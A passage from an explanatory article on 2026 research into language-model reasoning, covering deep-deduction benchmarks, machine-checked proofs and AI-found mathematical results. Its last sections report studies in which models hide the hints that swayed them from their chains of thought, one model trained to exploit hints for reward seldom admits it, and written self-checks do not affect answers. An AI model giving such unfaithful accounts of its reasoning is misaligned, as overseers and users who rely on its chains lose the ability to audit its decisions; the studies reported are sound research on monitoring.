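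The models hardly wrote enough to work through the deepest problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens for each of the 5,600 statements, barely enough to name them. Al-Negheimish and colleagues limited most models to 64,000 tokens, which might have been too few for a complete proof at that depth, and they accept that a higher limit could help. But the limit can't explain the failures just beyond depth 10, where a full proof would take a few thousand tokens.

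### Is it the depth or the amount of text?

Deeper proofs come with longer programs, so the original results don't show whether depth or length causes the errors. A first statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the effect to length. Al-Negheimish and colleagues distrusted this result because depth and length rose almost in step. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of every even depth about each one, which varied the depth without changing the text. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models.

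| Proof depth | Program sized for the question | Program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 only asks whether a particular fact is in the program. The extra text alone lowered accuracy on these questions by nearly 14 points. Within the longer text, accuracy fell by another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. Length and depth therefore reduced accuracy by similar amounts, at least for these four models up to depth 10.

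But the follow-up does not separate depth from the number of statements in the proof. A depth-10 question about one of these programs needs almost everything in the program, while a depth-2 question needs only a small part of it. The decline in the second column could come from the greater number of statements as much as from the longer path.

Larger problems were also harder on ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark of logic grid puzzles like Einstein's riddle, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues cite. Accuracy fell sharply once a puzzle had more than ten million possible solutions. A puzzle with five houses and four features per house already has about 207 million.

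### Plain chains and contradictory premises

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) seems to contradict PROLONG. It tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 implications between nonsense words (if A then B, if B then C, and so on). The models had to judge whether the last word in the chain was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". At 128 steps, 14 of the 16 models gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. Adding irrelevant rules to a four-step chain caused only a gradual decline in some models' accuracy.

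The models did much worse when premises contradicted each other. In these prompts, A was true and a chain of implications from A to F made C true, but another premise stated that C was false. Islam and colleagues counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models that answered without a long chain of thought almost never chose it, while the nine reasoning models chose it in 7.5% to 72.5% of cases.

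The right answer to every plain chain was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions. The seven models that answered directly scored 100% on the chains and at most 0.3% on the contradictions. They could write no more than 128 tokens, so they can't have written out a chain of 128 steps. They may have followed it internally, but their scores are no evidence that they did. Most of the reasoning models' results are better evidence of deduction, because those models also answered "Indeterminate" when something was wrong, but each figure rests on 20 prompts or fewer. A yes-or-no question about a long chain can also have a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai's ordering task did.

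The contradiction result needs a similar caution. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so by the usual definition of validity any conclusion follows from them, and "True" is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt did not tell the models what to do about a contradiction. Their test measured whether a model points out the conflict without being asked, which someone relying on the answer would usually want.

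These points reconcile the two studies. A chain of 128 steps needs 128 statements, and after each one only a single rule continues it. A PROLONG proof of depth 22 needs about 44 times as many statements, and whenever a rule has several conditions, the solver has to finish one branch and come back for the others. A model that favours one answer can also score well if every question has that answer, but balanced questions reveal the bias. Differences between the models are too small to explain the gap, since Qwen3.5-9B was perfect on the 128-step chains, while Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family, struggled with PROLONG.

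### Proofs that a program checks line by line

Both of these tests score only the final answer. ProofGrid requires a full proof, and a program checks each line of it. Konstantine Arkoudas, whose 21 problems GPT-4 had failed in 2023, built it with Serafim Batzoglou, and in April 2026 they published results for 24 models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. The models write in a small proof language that the prompt explains in a few pages with examples. Besides filling gaps in proofs, they have to write whole proofs for several sets of problems:

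- **Simple logic:** 400 short problems, most with no more than three basic statements.
- **Faulty circuits:** 200 problems that describe how a circuit should work and report a wrong output. The model has to prove that at least one component is broken. These proofs are about ten times as long as those for simple logic.
- **Hard combinations:** 300 problems in which many small formulas together rule something out.
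- **Hilbert proofs:** 200 short problems in a system with three kinds of axiom and one rule, which makes even obvious statements laborious to prove.

Models often had a correct plan but wrote a faulty proof. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained how the conclusion follows, then made a mistake in the first lines of the formal proof. The proof language reads "A and B and C" as "A and (B and C)", so the left part is A, but Gemini treated "A and B" as the left part. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore wrote a lenient version of their checker, which overlooks slips like this one or a missing bracket and stops at the first serious error. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of proofs that the strict checker accepted, followed by the percentage that the lenient one accepted.

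| Model | Simple logic | Faulty circuits | Hard combinations | Hilbert proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-5 | 62 / 92 | 3 / 41 | 33 / 37 | 11 / 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 99 | 10 / 14 | 41 / 44 | 14 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 / 98 | 12 / 87 | 49 / 53 | 26 / 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 99 | 44 / 94 | 67 / 72 | 55 / 71 |

On the circuits, GPT-5.2 usually found the proof but rarely wrote it down without a slip, which is the clearest example of the gap between finding a proof and writing it correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer small slips per line on the circuits than any other model, but rarely found a proof. The gap is small for the hard combinations because those proofs use an even simpler language, in which a step only names the statements it follows from.

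Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that even a brilliant logician would make some mistakes in a new notation, so the lenient score may be fairer. But they also note that the notation is simple and the prompt explains it, so failing to keep to it is arguably a failure of reasoning too. In practice, how much these mistakes matter depends on who uses the proof, since a person can read past a misplaced bracket but another program usually can't.

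Even the lenient scores on the hard combinations are far from perfect, and length is not the main reason. Some of the easiest families in this set have the largest problems. One of the hard families relies on a counting argument. Suppose five guests at a party each say that they shook hands with an odd number of the others. This is impossible, because five odd numbers add up to an odd total, but each handshake adds one to the counts of two guests, so the total must be even. Any four of the claims could be true together, so no smaller group of premises reveals the contradiction. The models are given only many small formulas of this kind and have to discover the counting argument themselves. On a related family that also hides a counting argument, no model solved as many as 40% of the problems. For one provable problem, GPT-5.2 offered a supposed counterexample instead of a proof, a mistake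 that resembles the drift towards "unprovable" in PROLONG.

The best models checked long proofs better than they wrote them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave them 300 finished proofs, mostly of 20 to 150 lines, and asked them to find the first error, if there was one. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 96% of them correctly and GPT-5.2 judged 84% correctly. These figures overstate the models' ability somewhat, because only 53 proofs contained an error and accepting every proof would score 82%. On the faulty proofs alone, Gemini located the error in 88% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Apart from one family with much longer proofs, accuracy did not fall much as the proofs got longer. A checker can consider each line on its own, without having to decide what to derive next as a writer does.

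### Errors that a model makes but can also recognise

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also took individual steps out of the models' proofs for the hard combinations and asked the same models whether each conclusion followed. The models often rejected steps that they had written themselves. To measure this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an epistemic stability index:

stability = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

Here r is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects when given that step alone. The index is 1 if this never happens and 0 if it happens in every proof. The scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.2, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

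By Arkoudas and Batzoglou's formula, the chance that one of a model's proofs conflicts with its own judgement is about 20% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for the two models with the lowest score. They put it at nearly 40% for GPT-5.2, which overlooks the logarithm in the formula. The problem is therefore smaller than they suggest, but still serious. Among failed proofs alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.14 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.38. By the same formula, about 73% of Gemini's failed proofs and 41% of GPT-5.2's contained an error that the model could recognise.

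A model may be able to judge a small inference correctly and still get it wrong while it is also planning a proof and keeping track of earlier results. That ability gives it a chance to find its own mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the model will get such steps right in a long proof.

Errors also tend to cluster. Arkoudas and Batzoglou counted about 0.9 logical errors per 100 lines for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Gemini wrote more correct proofs. Gemini should have done worse if errors fell at random, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer proofs. The comparison is rough, because the count omits lines that the checker could not read, which favours a model with untidier proofs. But it is another reason not to estimate how long a chain a model can sustain by compounding a single error rate over every step.

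### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models in these tests. The GPT-6 series replaced GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 4.7, and Gemini 4 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot has also followed Kimi K2.6, one of the open models in PROLONG, with K3.1 Pro. None of the three 2026 studies includes these newer models, and Islam and colleagues tested only open models small enough to run locally.

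These limits have risen quickly. On ProofGrid's hard combinations, under the lenient checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 33%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72%. On the circuits, GPT-5 proved 41%, GPT-5.1 82% and GPT-5.2 87%. Models have the most room to improve on the Hilbert proofs. On a harder set of 50, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six and GPT-5.2 three, while five of the other six models tested solved none. The models in these tests worked alone. In research mathematics, AI systems that could use a proof checker produced far longer proofs in 2026.

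## What do the mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026 show about reasoning?

New proofs of old open problems are the strongest evidence that language models reason, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written and mathematicians can check each step. Three notable results from 2026 differ in how much people contributed and in who or what checked the proofs.

### Points at distance one

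In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at distance one, which gives about 2n pairs. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², an inner point of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, so shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 raises the count to about 8n. For large n, the best known arrangement had about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

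On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that Erdős was wrong. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The old arrangement comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more unit distances. It shows that suitable systems exist by using theorems that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not connected with this problem.

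The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The model apparently worked without a proof checker. Asked about this in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use proof checkers when they reason. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and did not report in its announcement how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

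### A faster way to solve logic puzzles

The second result concerns a logic problem. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as finding out whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a given expression is true. In 3-SAT, one version of the problem, the expression is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million billion for 50 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best method for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

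In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent, which makes a lucky accident less likely.

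The result does not speed up any real computation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for one million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

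Alpöge contributed more to this proof than anyone did to the first versions of the other two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results from October. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked on a simpler problem, and steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the hypothesis. He says Claude then went well ahead of him and made suggestions that astonished him. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could do alone.

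Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. He explained that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, so no group of mathematicians could have checked them the way others had checked the unit distance proof.

### What a proof checker certifies

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, saves mathematicians from much of the repeated checking of their own work. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author has to write the numbers as 2k and 2m, name k + m as the number whose double is the sum, and justify 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) by a rule that Lean already has. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

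This is the strictest form of the step test. It also rules out premise smuggling, because an author who can't prove a claim has to declare it as an axiom, and anyone can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did so for Alpöge's proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release. It gives four reasons:

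- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported this statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have bent it to fit.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two separate tools found that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
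- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a further check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that an independent kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and results without finding an error. He also links to a check of a shortened, 76,000-line proof from 25 November.

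A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what people had in mind, so the statement is worth reviewing too. Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement about 3-SAT is a correct version of the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the written proof gives. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

A checked proof also doesn't show how its author found it. The Lean code would be the same whether it came from a person or a model, on the first attempt or the thousandth, so information about failures has to come from other records. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. Only 42% of the results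 came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a proof becomes mathematics only when people criticise it, absorb it and share the intuition behind it. On this view, hundreds of unread proofs are a form of pollution. Some proofs do teach people something. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, concluded with some qualification that the unit distance proof had improved the understanding of geometry. For the Riemann hypothesis, the work of understanding has barely begun. Rubinstein's 265-page guide from 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others without proving any of them outright. Lipton's objection concerns the value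 of such proofs to mathematicians. It doesn't challenge their validity, which is what matters for whether a model reasons.

### Are the proofs recombined training text?

Sceptics can explain a new proof in two ways. The simpler explanation is that the solution was already in the training data. This has happened with some of Erdős's problems. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT turned up forgotten solutions to nine of them, and that most of AI's early help with his list was an advanced kind of literature search. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that even without AI, mathematicians had found that some problems on the list had been solved years earlier.

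This explanation doesn't fit the problems that mathematicians care about most, because somebody would have noticed a published solution. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. People found some of the recent solutions with heavy AI assistance, so the count measures what AI added to mathematics rather than what models did alone.

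There is good evidence for the second explanation, that the models combined known techniques without inventing anything. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the tools in the unit distance proof were not new, and quotes Bubeck as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one worked. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls these solutions "deeply creative" and says that the two problems could hardly be further apart.

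But mathematicians also work mostly by combining known techniques, and a combination proves something only if it is valid. Suppose a proof applies ten theorems in order, and a model knows 10,000. That allows 10⁴⁰ sequences, almost all of which prove nothing. The model could narrow the choice a great deal by learning from its training text which ideas tend to go together. But even when the ideas come from recombination, the proof requires inference, because someone or something has to work out whether each theorem applies and what follows from it. In the unit distance proof, the model did this without a checker.

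The models don't appear to have mostly found counterexamples by trying large numbers of candidates, which would take little deduction. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share for OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372. A counterexample can also take a long argument, as the one to Erdős's conjecture did.

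### Why the same kind of system fails on simple deductions

In the month when two AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers reported that GPT-5.5 often failed on PROLONG's proofs of depth 20. The companies used internal models for the refutations, and these were probably stronger than GPT-5.5. Three other differences between the two cases matter at least as much.

The first is effort. Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find its 3-SAT algorithm, about 700 times as many as GPT-5.5 used on PROLONG, which averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI's October results took 1 million to 20 million tokens each, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that AI systems can keep going longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

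Scoring also differs, because PROLONG counts every wrong answer, whereas an open problem counts as solved after a single success. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Many attempts help only if someone can pick out the right one, which is possible for proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding it.

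Checking along the way also stops errors from accumulating. Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 files averaging about 97 lines each. If, for illustration, a model has a 90% chance of writing each file correctly, its chance of getting them all right the first time is practically zero. But if a checker rejects the faulty files and the model rewrites them, it needs only about 195,000 attempts in total. Later proofs can then use each proved result as a single step. A model working through a PROLONG program in its chain of thought has no such checker.

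### Work without an automatic check

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats results like the unit distance proof as existence proofs, which show what AI can do but not how often it does it. OpenAI says the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The unit distance proof supports this to some extent, because it came from a general-purpose model that apparently had no checker to correct it. A model that could only imitate the look of a proof would be very unlikely to produce a long, valid one on a question where experts expected the opposite answer.

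Much of the published proofs' dependability comes from discarding failed attempts. A company that asks a model once whether a policy covers a claim gets whatever answer that one attempt produces, and a wrong denial looks much like a correct one. Neither the number of open mathematical problems a model has solved nor its success rate on them predicts its error rate on such questions, which are usually far easier. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people need models to be right for the right reasons, including in fields where nobody can verify the answer.

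Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, which needs answers that a program can check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

An insurer could in principle write a policy in formal rules and have a program check every inference from them. The program's conclusions would still depend on the premises, such as whether the water came from a burst pipe or a flood, and on a correct translation of the policy's wording into those rules. Zheng and colleagues found that automatically translating everyday English into formal logic is harder than it sounds.

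## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

An insurer that uses an LLM to decide claims might keep each chain of thought as a record of the reasons for the decision. The record is useful only if the model actually decided for those reasons. For example, a claim file might contain an employee's note saying that the customer seems dishonest, and the model might refuse the claim and write that the policy excludes flood damage. If it would have approved the claim without the note, then the note decided the case and the chain of thought omits it, even if the argument about flood damage is good.

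Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer. It is separate from validity, so the argument about floods may be valid but unfaithful, and an invalid chain may faithfully show how the model made a mistake. Researchers mainly test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions using it, or by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

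Many people assume that the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treated the chain as a way to interpret the model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with people who could not check an answer themselves. Seeing the chain or a summary of it made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was right.

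Firms that use the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains private.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this experiment and a 2025 Anthropic study that applied the idea to reasoning models. Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints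 for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions from general exams and graduate-level science. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In these cases, the models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The DeepSeek result suggests that the company's models have become much better at acknowledging hints since R1, but the measurements are imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

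A model's chain of thought can reveal influences that its visible answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. It acknowledged the hint in its visible answer in the remaining cases, about a third of the total.

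In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They generated 128 chains for each question, because a model that simply leaves things out should mention the hint in some of them. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains would reach about the same figure, and a firm normally reads just one chain. Generating more chains hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

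Their other argument is stronger. They took chains that did not mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. In those cases the chain helped produce the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. A model that has seen the professor's opinion may write an argument for the professor's answer and then follow that argument. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the chain affects the answer, but it helps the insurer less, because the insurer's record would still omit the employee's note.

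Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode reviewed its own solutions in a new chat and found fault with all 13 that people had confirmed to contain a plainly illogical step. The study concludes that the strongest models are aware of these errors. However, Claude also found fault with 40 of its 56 other solutions, so it may just have been quick to criticise.

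### Altering the chain

In an early test, described in the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, researchers cut models' chains of thought short or added mistakes to them to see whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and not at all for others.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. They altered these beginnings in five ways, using 100 problems for each. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average. Leaving out steps lowered it by about two points, and adding irrelevant steps by less than one. The table shows how some of the models did with a correct beginning and with one containing an arithmetic error.

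| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend, and then gives away half of the total, which leaves him with 28. When the given solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, the given solution contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, corrected it to 33 and got the right answer.

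The larger models' resistance to errors does not show that they ignore their chains. School problems are easy for them, so they could redo the calculation. The prompt also presented the faulty steps as somebody else's work, so the test partly measures how well the models check other people's solutions.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a model's own chain matters. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in those too, and averaged the two changes:

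score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the probability falls from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 24% when they contain errors, the step's score is half of 0.02 + 0.06, or 0.04. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 30% of steps were decorative for Nemotron 3 Super, about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains largely preserved accuracy.

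But a model may need a decorative step to write the next one. In the example of the failed pump, the step about the guard waking is enough to answer the question about the dog, but the model needed the earlier steps to write it. Early steps may also score low because the model is still too far from the answer for one number to make a difference.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 300 chains with the low-scoring steps removed. The average length of the model's own chains then fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy on competition mathematics stayed at 88%. The model could therefore do without about a third of its text. Zhao and colleagues report a 66% reduction, but that is roughly the share that remained.

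Some of the decorative steps were checks of the model's own work. In one experiment, the earlier steps contained errors, and the model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. An auditor who reads "let me verify this" therefore can't assume that the check affected the answer.

### Dots and borrowed search logs

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found a task on which a model still benefits from a chain of thought when meaningless symbols replace the words. A small transformer had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. With 12 three-digit numbers, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, and always right when a row of dots came before the answer.

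The dots work because each one gives the network another place to compute. At one dot it can add a pair of items, and in the next layer it can look for a third item that cancels the sum. None of this computation appears in the text. The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written chains that split the problem into independent parts; chains in which each step depended on earlier results did not teach it to do so. At the time, commercial models gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions.

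Some newer models do gain a little accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a two-hop task about the positions of letters from 61% to 70%. Counting before the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that required adding two facts.

Kambhampati's group went further and trained models on chains about the wrong problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned only the solutions. Others also learned to write the log of a standard search program, which lists each square the program considers and its estimated distance from the goal. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the logs, so each maze came with another maze's log.

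On mazes like those in training, the model trained only on solutions solved 10.0%, the one trained with correct logs 79.9%, and the one trained with shuffled logs 83.3%. On a type of maze that can contain loops, the model trained with correct logs solved 56.2% and the one trained with shuffled logs 89.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the model trained with correct logs to 89.1% as well, but the share of its right answers that had a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The models did not write more for harder problems. One that had trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long logs when the start and goal lay in open space with no walls.

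The shuffled logs cannot have contained the calculation, so the models must have found the paths internally. The extra tokens may have helped in the same way as the dots. This proves that intermediate text can be useful without making sense, but not that the text of large reasoning models is irrelevant, because these were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the same three kinds of data, but that was still a maze task.

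### When the chain carries the computation

Neither dots nor internal computation can replace a written chain on every problem. A row of dots lets a transformer do more work in parallel without adding successive steps, so a transformer with dots has the same theoretical limits as one that answers immediately.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how a model's reliance on its chain of thought varies with task difficulty. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

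These figures partly measure how easily the model can be misled. Errors spread in 53.7% of cases on questions about global facts, which need little calculation, probably because the model didn't know enough to reject a false statement. Results on long arithmetic problems are more informative. A wrong number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while false statements, such as a confident claim that a certain answer is right, did so in at most 24.2%. This is consistent with the model using the written numbers to calculate.

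A right answer after an altered step is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or read it and corrected the mistake, and only ignoring it suggests that the model doesn't use the chain to reach its answer. Jia and Mu used an LLM to distinguish these cases, but the share of unaffected answers it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. They also tested a small model with reasoning training, which carried fewer errors through to its answers, apparently because it had learned to check its work.

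METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for judging the chain of thought by its usefulness. Experiments in its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggest that chains may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if they omit some influences on the answer. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad for tasks in which a model must plan or remember intermediate results.

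For the insurer, this means the chain is probably least trustworthy as a record when the question is easy. If a claim depends on one exclusion, the model can decide in a single pass and write any plausible reason afterwards. The model is more likely to need its written steps for a claim with a dozen interdependent conditions, although it can still omit what led it to choose those steps. Models can also answer a growing range of questions without writing out steps, so chains may become less informative for questions of moderate difficulty.

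### Retrieval, human-like reasoning or an unreliable report

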